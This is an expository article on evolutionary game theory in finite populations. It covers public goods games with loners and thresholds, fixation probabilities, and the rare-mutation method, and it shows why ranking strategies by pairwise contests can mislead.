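# Evolution of cooperation in group games when mutations are rare: why comparing strategies two at a time can mislead

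## What is a multiplayer social dilemma, and how is its evolution modelled?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when each individual's success depends on what the others do. Biologists apply it to inherited traits, and social scientists apply it to habits that people copy from one another. One of its oldest problems is cooperation, meaning behaviour that helps others but disadvantages the individual. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) give examples in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, including musk oxen defending their young against wolves and yeast cells releasing enzymes that also benefit other cells. Such cases are social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

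Many social dilemmas involve whole groups. Models of them usually describe a finite population in which new behaviours occasionally appear through mutation. To keep the calculations manageable, researchers often assume that mutations are so rare that only two behaviours compete at once. This assumption can give misleading results when three or more behaviours are possible.

### The linear public goods game

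The standard model of a group dilemma is the linear public goods game. For example, in a group of $d = 5$ players, each player either cooperates by paying $c = 1$ into a common pot or defects by paying nothing. The pot is multiplied by $r = 3$ and split equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each unit paid in therefore returns 3/5 = 0.6 to every player, including the one who paid it. If $j$ of the other four players cooperate, a cooperator earns $0.6(j+1) - 1$ and a defector earns $0.6j$.

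| Cooperators among the other four players | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more in every row, so a player who cares only about their own payoff should defect whatever the others do. In general the gain from defecting is $c(1 - r/d)$. But if all five players defect they earn nothing, while if all five cooperate they earn 2 each. The dilemma exists whenever $r$ lies between 1 and $d$. If $r$ is below 1, the pot is worth less than the contributions, so the group does better when nobody contributes. If $r$ is above $d$, each player gets back more from their own contribution than they put in.

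The 0.4 is the difference in payoff between one player's two choices when the rest of the group stays the same. The difference between a cooperator and a defector in the same group is larger. In a group with three cooperators, each cooperator earns 0.8 and each defector earns 1.8, a difference of exactly $c$. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) distinguish these two comparisons in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* because they can point in opposite directions. With $r = 6$, a player who switches to cooperation gains 0.2, but any defector in the group still earns 1 more than any cooperator. Which comparison matters for evolution depends on how groups form, as the averages below show.

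The linear game is a simplification. Hauert and McAvoy quote an earlier claim that nobody has reported a linear public good outside behavioural experiments. In a fishery or a cooperative hunt, the value of one more contribution usually depends on how many others have contributed.

### Writing down a game with more strategies

A strategy is a fixed rule of behaviour that individuals can inherit or imitate. Cooperating and defecting are two strategies, and many models add a third. Traulsen and Hauert discuss the "loner", who stays out of the game in return for a small fixed income while the remaining players share the pot.

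With $n$ strategies and groups of size $d$, a player's payoff depends on their own strategy and on how many of the $d - 1$ co-players use each strategy. There are $\binom{d+n-2}{d-1}$ possible combinations of co-players, the number of ways to put $d - 1$ identical balls into $n$ boxes (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024, *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*). With two strategies in groups of five, there are 5 combinations for each strategy, hence the ten payoffs in the table above. A third strategy raises this to 15 combinations and 45 payoffs. For example, suppose a cooperator's co-players are two cooperators, one defector and one loner. The three contributions become a pot of 9, four participants share it, and the cooperator nets 9/4 − 1 = 1.25.

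This list of payoffs ignores players' positions in the group, which sometimes matter. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) mentions lionesses in Etosha National Park, some of which flush out prey from the flanks while others lie in ambush, and which hunt more successfully from their preferred positions. When position matters, a full description needs $n^d$ payoffs for $n$ strategies in groups of $d$ players, or 243 for three strategies in groups of five. If groups form at random, however, averaging over the positions reduces these to the shorter list.

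Some group games need fewer numbers still. In the linear public goods game every cooperating co-player adds 0.6 to a player's payoff, whatever the others do. One game in a group of five is therefore equivalent to four separate two-player games, in each of which a cooperator pays 0.1 and hands the partner 0.6. Hauert and McAvoy call such games additive: each co-player's effect on a payoff is independent of the other co-players, so the payoff is a sum over pairs. If $b_{ij}$ is what a player with strategy $i$ gets from one co-player with strategy $j$, and $k_j$ co-players use strategy $j$, the payoff is $\sum_j b_{ij}k_j$. (Some authors use the word more narrowly. In *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) a two-player game is additive only if each payoff splits into one part due to the player and one part due to the partner.)

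The loner game is not additive, because the value of a cooperating partner depends on how many others share the pot. A public goods game with a threshold is not additive either. Suppose the pot in the example pays out only if at least three of the five players contribute. If only one co-player contributes, a player's own contribution is lost. If two co-players contribute, a third contribution triggers the payout, and the player who makes it earns 0.8 instead of 0. If three do, the pot pays out either way, and defecting is again better by 0.4.

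### Average payoffs in a population

Now let the group be a random draw from a population of $N$ individuals, each with a fixed strategy. Every individual is equally likely to end up with every other; the usual term for this is a well-mixed population. Suppose that $i$ individuals are cooperators. The four co-players of a cooperator come from the other $N - 1$ individuals, of whom $i - 1$ cooperate. The co-players of a defector come from a pool that contains all $i$ cooperators. So the expected number of cooperating co-players is $(d-1)(i-1)/(N-1)$ for a cooperator and $(d-1)i/(N-1)$ for a defector. Since each of them is worth the same amount, $rc/d$, these averages are all that the calculation needs:

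$$\pi_C = \frac{rc}{d}\left(1 + \frac{(d-1)(i-1)}{N-1}\right) - c, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{rc}{d}\cdot\frac{(d-1)\,i}{N-1}.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $i$ altogether:

$$\pi_C - \pi_D = \frac{rc}{d}\cdot\frac{N-d}{N-1} - c.$$

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, derive the same expression by summing over every possible group. With $d = 5$, $c = 1$ and $r = 3$, the payoff difference is about −0.42 in a population of 100 and −0.53 in a population of 20, and it approaches the −0.4 in the table as $N$ grows. It is more negative in finite populations because nobody can be their own co-player, so a defector's potential co-players always include one more cooperator than a cooperator's do. When the group is the entire population ($N = d$), the difference is −1, the same as the payoff difference between a cooperator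 and a defector within a single group.

When $r = 6$, cooperators in a population of 100 earn about 0.15 more than defectors on average, although they earn less than the defectors in every mixed group. Their average is higher because the groups they play in tend to contain more cooperators, counting themselves. In a population of ten, they earn 0.33 less than defectors. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) considers the limiting case in which everyone plays in one group. Contributing is then the rational choice if $r$ exceeds the group size, but evolution still favours those who contribute nothing, because imitation and reproduction depend on relative success.

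### Imitation and reproduction

Payoffs affect the mix of strategies in the population through an update rule, applied to one individual at a time. The Fermi rule, which is widely used to model social learning, is named after a function in statistical physics. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses this rule in its pairwise comparison process. With mutation included, one update works as follows.

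1. Pick one individual at random, the learner.
2. With a small probability $u$, the learner adopts a strategy at random, regardless of payoffs. This is a mutation, and the update ends here.
3. Otherwise pick a second individual at random, the role model, and compare the payoff of the learner, $\pi_L$, with that of the role model, $\pi_M$.
4. The learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

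$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_M - \pi_L)}}.$$

If the two payoffs are equal, $p$ is one half. If the role model earns more, $p$ is higher but never reaches 1. A learner also sometimes copies a less successful role model.

The Moran process, from population genetics, models births and deaths. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness. Fitness increases with payoff $\pi$. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy, except that with probability $u$ it gets a random one instead. A randomly chosen individual then dies, so the population stays at $N$. The original version sets fitness to $1 - w + w\pi$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, which can be negative when payoffs are negative. In the example, a lone cooperator earns −0.4, so its fitness falls below zero once $w$ exceeds about 0.71. Setting fitness to $e^{\beta\pi}$ instead keeps it positive.

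With that choice and without mutation, the two processes agree closely. In both, the probability that the next update removes a cooperator is $e^{-\beta(\pi_C - \pi_D)}$ times the probability that it adds one. For $\beta = 1$ and $N = 100$, this factor is about 1.53, however many cooperators there are. The processes differ in how often an update changes the population.

### Selection intensity, drift and mutation

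The selection intensity $\beta$ sets how strongly payoff differences affect who is copied or who reproduces. In the population of 100, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches with probability 0.51 if $\beta = 0.1$, 0.60 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 if $\beta = 10$. In the limit $\beta \to \infty$, learners always copy a more successful role model and never a less successful one.

A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player counterpart of the public goods game, in a population of 20. Cooperators had a reasonable chance of taking over only at $\beta = 0.01$. Selection was stronger than this value suggests, because payoffs in that model add up over all encounters and defectors earned 21 points more than cooperators. The product of $\beta$ and this difference is 0.21, about half of what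 $\beta = 1$ produces in the public goods example above. Population size also matters. Chance has a larger effect in small populations, so Hauert and McAvoy measure the effective strength of selection by the product of selection intensity and $N$.

At $\beta = 0$, payoffs have no influence and only neutral drift remains. The number of cooperators is equally likely to go up or down by one until it reaches 0 or $N$. Each individual's strategy is equally likely to take over, so a single mutant does so with probability $1/N$. This is the benchmark for the fixation probability, which is central to the method of rare mutations. Drift persists when $\beta$ is positive, which is why a cooperator can, by chance, take over a population of defectors.

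Without mutation, a finite population always ends up with everyone using the same strategy, and imitation can't change this because there is nobody different left to copy. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, a study of emotional strategies in social dilemmas, introduces mutation for this reason. When the mutation rate $u$ is above zero, the population never settles permanently, so the natural measure of a strategy's success is its abundance, meaning its average share of the population over the long run. At $u = 1$ everyone picks strategies at random, so in a game with three strategies each has an abundance of one third, whatever the payoffs. The interesting cases lie between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$. Mutation represents genetic error in a biological model, and experimentation or copying mistakes in a social one.

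### The triangle diagram

With two strategies, a single number describes the population, so a line can represent all its possible states. With three strategies, the states are usually shown as an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents a population that uses only one strategy, each edge represents mixtures of two, and the interior represents mixtures of all three. A point's closeness to a corner shows the share of that corner's strategy. Four strategies require a tetrahedron.

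A population of 100 can occupy 5,151 points of the triangle: 3 corners, 297 points on the edges and 4,851 in the interior. Imitation can move the population from the interior to an edge and from an edge to a corner, but only mutation can move it back.

The game with loners shows how to read such a diagram. On the edge between cooperators and defectors, the population moves towards defectors. On the edge between defectors and loners, it moves towards loners, because a loner's small income is better than a share of a pot to which nobody contributes. On the edge between loners and cooperators, it moves towards cooperators once there are at least two cooperators to play the game. Selection therefore moves the population around the boundary in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The edges alone do not show what happens in the interior, where all three strategies meet in the same groups.

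The replicator equation, $\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$, replaces the random process when the population is infinitely large. The share $x_i$ of a strategy grows if its payoff $\pi_i$ is above the population average $\bar{\pi}$ and shrinks if it is below. Because the equation is deterministic, a stable mixture of strategies persists indefinitely, whereas a finite population without mutation eventually loses all strategies but one.

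### Two players or two strategies

The word "pairwise" can refer to the number of players in a game or to the number of strategies in a population, and confusing the two makes the rest of the subject hard to follow. Rock-paper-scissors has two players and three strategies, while the public goods game in the table has five players and two strategies. A two-strategy analysis of the game with loners compares cooperators with defectors, defectors with loners, and loners with cooperators, but in each case individuals still play in groups of five.

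Intuitions from small games can fail in larger ones. Gokhale and Traulsen count the isolated mixtures of all strategies in which every strategy earns the same payoff, which are rest points of the replicator equation. A two-player game has at most one such mixture, however many strategies it has, but a game with $d$ players and $n$ strategies can have up to $(d-1)^{n-1}$. A five-player game can therefore have up to 4 with two strategies and up to 16 with three. Games that reach the maximum are rare, but when Gokhale and Traulsen drew payoffs at random for games with four players and three strategies, about 24% had two or more such mixtures.

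## How does the rare-mutation method reduce many strategies to contests between two?

Calculating a strategy's exact abundance requires knowing how often the population visits every possible mix of strategies. In a population of 100, three strategies give 5,151 mixes, which is manageable, but 16 strategies give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The rare-mutation method keeps only the uniform states, in which everyone uses the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) justified this with a theorem in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, which they proved for processes where a strategy that has disappeared can return only through mutation.

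### From a random process to jumps between uniform states

Suppose that everyone in the population defects. Imitation changes nothing until a mutation occurs, which takes roughly $1/u$ updates. If the mutant is a cooperator, the population now contains two strategies, and chance and selection eventually remove one of them. How long this takes depends on the payoffs, the population size and the selection intensity, but not on $u$. If $u$ is small enough, one strategy almost always disappears before the next mutation, and the population is uniform again. A third strategy can enter only if a mutation occurs while the first two are both still present.

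Fudenberg and Imhof show that when mutations occur at a small rate $\varepsilon$, the population spends a share of time proportional to $\varepsilon$ in mixtures of two strategies, and a share that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ in mixtures of three or more. The rest of the time, everyone uses the same strategy. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the payoffs in the interior of the triangle, where all three strategies are present, therefore stop affecting the result.

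The proof uses only the moments when the population is uniform. The sequence of uniform states is a simpler random process called the embedded Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. For small $\varepsilon$, the probability of a jump from "all play X" to "all play Y" approaches the probability that a single Y mutant appears, multiplied by the probability that this mutant takes over.

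The theorem requires that two mutants almost never appear in a uniform population at the same moment. The Fermi process meets this condition because it changes one individual at a time. In the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the whole population in every generation, two can appear together, but with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The theorem also requires the embedded chain to have only one long-run distribution. It does if every kind of mutant appears and has some chance of taking over, as under the Fermi rule with finite $\beta$.

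The second condition fails, for example, if the pot in the public goods game pays out only when all five players contribute, and if learners never copy a less successful role model. A lone cooperator among defectors then loses its contribution, and a lone defector among cooperators deprives its group of the payout. Neither can spread, so both uniform states last forever in the embedded chain, and the theorem doesn't determine how much time the population spends in each.

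Fudenberg and Imhof also assumed that, with mutation, the population can get from any mix of strategies to any other. In *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, McAvoy (2015) extended their theorem with an alternative proof that assumes only that the process has a unique long-run distribution. This proof covers, for example, a process in which one strategy can die out and never reappear by mutation. *How small are small mutation rates?* gives bounds on how rare the mutations have to be, and these depend on the type of game.

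### The probability that a single mutant takes over

The fixation probability of a mutant follows from a short calculation. Take a population with two strategies, A and B, and let $i$ be the number of A-players. Let $T_i^+$ be the probability that the next update raises $i$ by one, and $T_i^-$ the probability that it lowers $i$ by one. Let $\phi_i$ be the probability that A eventually takes over if it now has $i$ players. Clearly $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$. In between, the next update can go down, go up or change nothing, so

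$$\phi_i = T_i^-\phi_{i-1} + T_i^+\phi_{i+1} + (1 - T_i^- - T_i^+)\,\phi_i.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i = \gamma_i\,(\phi_i - \phi_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{T_i^-}{T_i^+}.$$

Each additional A-player therefore improves A's chances by $\gamma_i$ times as much as the one before. The first player adds $\phi_1$, the next adds $\gamma_1\phi_1$, the one after that adds $\gamma_1\gamma_2\phi_1$, and so on. Together the $N$ steps lead from 0 to 1, so they must sum to 1, and hence

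$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i}.$$

Traulsen and Hauert derive the formula this way for any process that changes one individual at a time. If selection is neutral, every $\gamma_i$ is 1 and the result is $1/N$, as expected.

Under the Fermi rule, and in the Moran process with exponential fitness, $\gamma_i = e^{-\beta\Delta(i)}$, where $\Delta(i)$ is the difference $\pi_A - \pi_B$ between the average payoffs in a population with $i$ A-players. Write $\rho_{B\to A}$ for the probability that one A mutant converts a population of B-players. Then

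$$\rho_{B\to A} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta(i)\right)}.$$

The payoff difference matters at every stage of the takeover, but most of all at the beginning, because the early values of $\Delta(i)$ appear in the largest number of sums. The same derivation gives the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, which is much simpler than either of them:

$$\frac{\rho_{B\to A}}{\rho_{A\to B}} = \exp\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Delta(i)\right).$$

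Here every mixed state counts equally.

### The transition matrix

With $n$ strategies, the embedded chain has $n$ states. If a mutant picks one of the $n$ strategies at random, a Y mutant appears in a population of X-players with probability $u/n$ per update. The chain therefore jumps from X to Y with probability $(u/n)\,\rho_{X\to Y}$. These probabilities are the off-diagonal entries of an $n \times n$ matrix. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying in the same state, so each row sums to 1.

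The long-run share of time that the population spends in each state, called the stationary distribution, follows from a balance: over a long period the chain must leave each state as often as it enters it. If $\lambda_X$ is the share of time in state X, then

$$\lambda_X\sum_{Y\neq X}\rho_{X\to Y} = \sum_{Y\neq X}\lambda_Y\,\rho_{Y\to X}.$$

The factor $u/n$ cancels, so the exact mutation rate doesn't matter as long as it is small enough. These equations, together with the requirement that the shares add up to 1, determine every $\lambda_X$. Since the population is almost always uniform, $\lambda_X$ is also the abundance of strategy X.

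For two strategies the solution is

$$\lambda_A = \frac{\rho_{B\to A}}{\rho_{B\to A} + \rho_{A\to B}}.$$

For three strategies, the share of the first is proportional to

$$\rho_{2\to1}\,\rho_{3\to1} + \rho_{3\to2}\,\rho_{2\to1} + \rho_{2\to3}\,\rho_{3\to1}.$$

Each product describes one way for both other states to lead to the first. Both can lead there directly, state 3 can go through state 2, or state 2 can go through state 3. The other two shares have the same form. The shares can therefore depend on all six fixation probabilities, including those between the second and third strategies, so one cannot determine the ranking by looking at each contest separately, especially if the strategies form a cycle.

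Fudenberg and Imhof work through a two-player game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself. In a uniform population, players earn 1 with the first strategy, 2.5 with the second and 4 with the third. A population of 10 spends about 72% of its time in the first uniform state, 6% in the second and 22% in the third, so it is usually in the one with the lowest payoff. In a population of 50, the shares are 8%, practically zero and 92%.

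These figures assume that all mutations are equally likely. Fudenberg and Imhof then made mutations away from the second strategy a hundred times rarer, as if its users made fewer mistakes. In the population of 10, the strategy's share rose from 6% to 87%. In the formula, every product in the shares of the first and third strategies contains exactly one jump out of the second, while the second's own share contains none, so its weight relative to theirs grows a hundredfold. In the population of 50, its share was still only 0.4%. The method's results therefore depend on the relative rates of different mutations, though not on the overall mutation rate.

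### The public goods game worked out

In the linear public goods game with $N = 100$, $d = 5$, $r = 3$ and $c = 1$, the payoff difference is −0.4242 in each of the 99 mixed states, so the sum of the differences is −42. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the time spent in all-cooperate to the time spent in all-defect is

$$\frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda_D} = \frac{\rho_{D\to C}}{\rho_{C\to D}} = e^{-0.1\times 42} = e^{-4.2} \approx 0.015,$$

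and cooperation holds for 0.015/1.015, or about 1.5% of the time.

The individual fixation probabilities show how this comes about. A lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.00063, so on average it takes about 1,600 attempts. A lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.042, or about one attempt in 24. A neutral mutant would succeed once in 100. The outcome is very sensitive to the selection intensity:

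| Selection intensity β | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Share of time in all-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0122 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.00063 | 0.042 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.35 | practically 0 |

Population size has a similar effect. In a population of 1,000, the sum of the differences is −402, and with $\beta = 0.1$ cooperation practically disappears. If $r$ rises to 6 in the population of 100, the sum becomes +15 and cooperation holds 82% of the time.

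### What group size changes

The calculation above involves groups of five, but only two strategies. For any such game, let $a_k$ be the payoff of an A-player with $k$ co-players who also use A, and $b_k$ the payoff of a B-player with $k$ co-players who use A. The difference $g_k = a_k - b_k$ is then the advantage of using A with those co-players. According to Gokhale and Traulsen, A replaces B more easily than B replaces A in a large population if the advantages add up to more than zero:

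$$g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{d-1} > 0.$$

The payoffs have equal weights because the population passes through every share $x$ of A-players on its way from one uniform state to the other, and each share counts equally. Averaged over all values of $x$, the probability of having $k$ co-players who use A is $1/d$ for every $k$. For small populations, Gokhale and Traulsen give the exact condition, $\sum_k (Na_k - a_{d-1}) > \sum_k (Nb_k - b_0)$. In the public goods example, the left side minus the right side is −210, and dividing by the group size of five gives −42 again. Both conditions apply at any selection intensity if fitness is exponential.

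Whether selection helps a single A mutant in the first place is a different matter. Here the benchmark is $1/N$, and the answer is simple only when selection is weak. The fixation formula then depends on a weighted sum in which $\Delta(i)$ counts $N - i$ times, so that early stages count more. For a large population, averaging over the states gives $g_k$ the weight $d - k$, and $\rho_{B\to A}$ exceeds $1/N$ if

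$$d\,g_0 + (d-1)\,g_1 + \dots + 2\,g_{d-2} + g_{d-1} > 0.$$

In groups of five, a player's payoff has a weight of 5 when none of the co-players uses A and a weight of 1 when all four do. Whether mutants do better than neutral ones therefore depends largely on what happens while they are rare.

With two players, this condition reduces to the one-third law, the best-known result in the research on finite populations that includes *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. Under this law, selection favours the mutant if A-players have a higher payoff than B-players when A makes up one third of the population. In a coordination game, where each strategy does better once it is common enough, A must therefore start to outperform B at a frequency below one third.

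Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, generalised the law to groups. In their version, one third becomes

$$\left(\frac{2}{d(d+1)}\right)^{1/(d-1)},$$

which is 0.41 for groups of three, 0.51 for groups of five and 0.64 for groups of ten. The formula follows from the weights $d - k$ if an A-player does better than a B-player by an amount $G$ when all co-players use A, and worse by an amount $L$ in every other group. The two strategies earn the same on average at the share $x^*$ for which $(x^*)^{d-1} = L/(G+L)$. The weights add up to $d(d+1)/2$, and only 1 of this total falls on the favourable group. The gain therefore outweighs the losses if $L/(G+L)$ is less than $2/[d(d+1)]$.

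The threshold rises with group size, but $x^*$ usually rises too, so cooperation is not necessarily easier in large groups. In the game where the pot pays out only if everyone contributes, $L = 1$ and $G = r - 1$, and the condition becomes $r > d(d+1)/2$, so the multiplier must exceed 3 in a pair and 15 in a group of five. Kurokawa and Ihara nevertheless find that larger groups help cooperation under certain conditions.

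Their law also applies only to games with a suitable structure. A general group game can have several mixtures at which both strategies earn the same. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) point out in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that the condition for beating a neutral mutant then no longer depends directly on where these mixtures lie, so one has to use the weighted sums instead.

### When each strategy invades the other

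The two criteria can disagree because they weight the payoffs differently. If A passes the test with weights $d - k$ but fails the test with equal weights, its fixation probability is above $1/N$ and B's is higher still. Each strategy is then more likely to replace the other than a neutral mutant would be. If A instead fails the first test but passes the second, both fixation probabilities are below $1/N$, and selection makes it harder for either strategy to replace the other.

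Two strategies can each invade the other in a two-player game, although Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) write that this is impossible. Suppose that two players each earn 1 if they use different strategies and nothing if they use the same one. The rarer strategy then always earns more. In a population of 100 with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a single mutant of either type a fixation probability of 0.038, almost four times the neutral value.

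In two-player games, two strategies cannot invade each other if a single mutant of either type starts at a disadvantage. There are only two payoff differences, so a mutant that loses at first can beat the neutral benchmark only by gaining enough later, and those gains protect its strategy from invasion by the other. In larger groups, the payoff difference can change sign more than once, which makes mutual invasion possible. Suppose that in groups of four, A earns 1 less than B if none of the three co-players uses A, 5 more if one does, 5 less if two do, and 1 more if all three do. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the test for A gives −4 + 15 − 10 + 1 = 2. The game is symmetric, so the test for B also gives 2. In a large population under weak selection, a single mutant of either type therefore does worse than the residents but still has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant,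 because its strategy earns more once enough residents have imitated it by chance.

### Separate populations for separate roles

So far, all players have come from one population, but in many games they have different roles, such as the sender and the receiver of a signal. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) extends the theorem to games with a separate population for each role. For two populations of 20 individuals, each with four possible strategies, the method tracks only the 16 states in which both populations are uniform, instead of about three million joint states.

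The fixation probabilities also become simpler. While a mutant spreads or dies out in one population, the other populations stay uniform, and the mutant plays only against their members. Its advantage $s$ over the residents therefore stays constant, and in the Moran process it takes over with probability

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1 - 1/(1+s)}{1 - 1/(1+s)^N}.$$

Veller and Hayward apply this to the battle of the sexes, a game in which a man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers rugby and she prefers ballet. Let $\eta$ be the selection strength. The two states in which everyone goes to the same event are equally common. The state in which everyone goes to their own favourite event is rarer than either of these by a factor of $(1+\eta)^{N-1}$, and the state in which everyone goes to the event they like less is rarer by a factor of $(1+2\eta)^{N-1}$. With 20 men, 20 women and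 $\eta = 0.1$, these factors are about 6 and 32. The result would be the same if men and women had different mutation rates.

### Why the method became standard

The method is used mainly because it takes little computation. With $n$ strategies, it requires computing $n(n-1)$ fixation probabilities, one for each ordered pair, and then solving $n$ linear equations. The computing time grows only as a polynomial in the number of strategies and the population size (*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, 2023). The output is also easy to interpret. A strategy's abundance is the share of time that the whole population spends using it, and given these abundances, the average level of cooperation depends only on how cooperative each strategy is when everyone uses it.

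*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to a group game that would otherwise be impractical to analyze. Players observe whether conditions call for joint action, send a signal that may be costly, and then cooperate or not depending on which signal the majority sent. This gives 16 strategies and therefore 240 fixation probabilities. In a population of 100 with groups of nine, at least one of the two strategies that signal the need for cooperation always prevailed when joint action was sometimes needed and sometimes not. The strategy that uses the costly signal to call for cooperation was usually the more common of the two, as long as the signal cost less than about half as much as cooperating.

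The same study shows why the whole matrix is necessary. Pacheco and colleagues call a strategy robust if selection opposes its replacement by any mutant. For some parameters, the strategy with the costly signal was robust, but the population almost never used it. For others, it was not robust, yet the population used it about 30% of the time. This can happen because robustness depends only on the jumps out of a state, while abundance also depends on the jumps into it.

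More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, applied the method to games in which the multiplier depends on the number of contributors. One might expect the whole schedule of returns to matter. In fact, the balance between cooperators and defectors depends only on the multiplier in a group where everyone contributes, $r(d)$. The sum of the payoff differences is

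$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Delta(i) = c\left(r(d)\,\frac{N-d}{d} + 1 - N\right).$$

A cooperator with $k$ cooperating co-players and a defector with $k+1$ of them receive the same share of the pot. Because the sum over $k$ weights all terms equally, these shares cancel, and only the share in a fully cooperative group remains. The game in which the pot pays out only with at least three contributors therefore gives the same −42 as the linear game, and the population again cooperates 1.5% of the time. The returns in other groups affect the two fixation probabilities, and so how often the population switches between states, but not their ratio.

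For a population of 100 and groups of five, cooperators are more abundant than defectors if $r(d)$ exceeds about 5.21. Wang and colleagues checked their predictions with simulations at a mutation rate of 0.001 and $\beta = 0.01$, and found the same result for linear, exponential and stepwise returns. Their formula for abundance holds only under weak selection. For the example with $r(d) = 3$, it gives 39.5% at $\beta = 0.01$, close to the exact 39.7%, but a negative number at $\beta = 0.1$. The ratio of fixation probabilities is not restricted to weak selection. When Wang and colleagues add a third strategy that fines defectors, they find that the abundances under weak selection depend only on the returns in groups made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of punishers.

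Researchers also use the method for repeated games. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) uses it, under the name Imhof–Nowak–Fudenberg process, to compare strategies over the long run.

Outside biology and economics, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, used the same rare-mutation limit to rank artificial agents. The strategies are trained programs, such as different versions of the Go program AlphaGo, and the payoffs are their win rates against one another. Each player position has its own population, and a program's rank depends on how much time the populations spend using it when selection is strong. The method can rank programs that beat one another in a cycle, and they tested it on Go, chess, poker and simulated football. They acknowledge that it follows only the flows along the edges between uniform states and loses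 detail about mixtures away from those edges.

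## Why can the results of pairwise contests not simply be added up?

The embedded chain combines the fixation probabilities of all pairs of strategies through a set of linear equations. Ranking strategies directly by their pairwise results, as in a league table, is correct when there are only two. With three or more, the ranking can be badly wrong, even when mutations are so rare that the chain itself is accurate.

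Public goods games in which players may abstain or punish are good examples. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) used them to explain how costly punishment could become established when it starts out rare. Traulsen and Hauert solve the same games for strong imitation, the limit $\beta \to \infty$. Most fixation probabilities are then 0, 1/2 or 1, so the chain can be solved by hand.

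### Cooperators, defectors and loners

In the game with loners, the population cycles around the edges of the triangle diagram. This requires $r$ to be smaller than the group size, and the loners' income $\sigma$ to lie between the zero payoff in a group of defectors and the $(r-1)c$ that each member of a fully cooperative group earns. Under strong imitation, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors, so $\rho_{C\to D} = \rho_{D\to L} = 1$.

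The step from loners to cooperators is less certain. The public goods game needs at least two participants, so a single cooperator earns $\sigma$ like everyone else, and a loner is as likely to copy the cooperator as the cooperator is to copy a loner. If the cooperator copies a loner, cooperation disappears. If a loner copies the cooperator, there are two cooperators, who earn $(r-1)c$ whenever they meet. They then do better on average than the loners and are certain to take over, so $\rho_{L\to C} = 1/2$.

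The three reverse invasions always fail. Over a long period the population must therefore make each jump in the cycle equally often, so

$$\lambda_C \cdot 1 = \lambda_D \cdot 1 = \lambda_L \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The shares have to add up to 1, so loners hold the population 50% of the time, and cooperators and defectors 25% each.

Adding up the pairwise results would give a three-way tie, since each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other. But loners are twice as common as either of the others because their state is the hardest to leave, and in a one-way cycle the share of time spent in a state is inversely proportional to the probability of leaving it. Loners therefore lead because the cooperators who replace them start slowly, not because loners beat defectors.

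Under strong imitation only the order of the payoffs matters, so these shares are the same for all values of $r$, $\sigma$ and $N$ that satisfy the conditions above. Traulsen and Hauert report that the replicator equation for an infinite population, by contrast, gives lasting oscillations if $r$ is above 2, but only brief bursts of cooperation followed by a return to abstention if $r$ is 2 or less. They cite an experiment by Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski in which people who could opt out of a public goods game went through the same cycle.

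Without loners, the population would always consist of defectors. The option to abstain raises the share of cooperators from 0% to 25%, even though abstaining involves no cooperation. With $r = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, however, the long-run average payoff is only 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is what everyone would earn by always abstaining.

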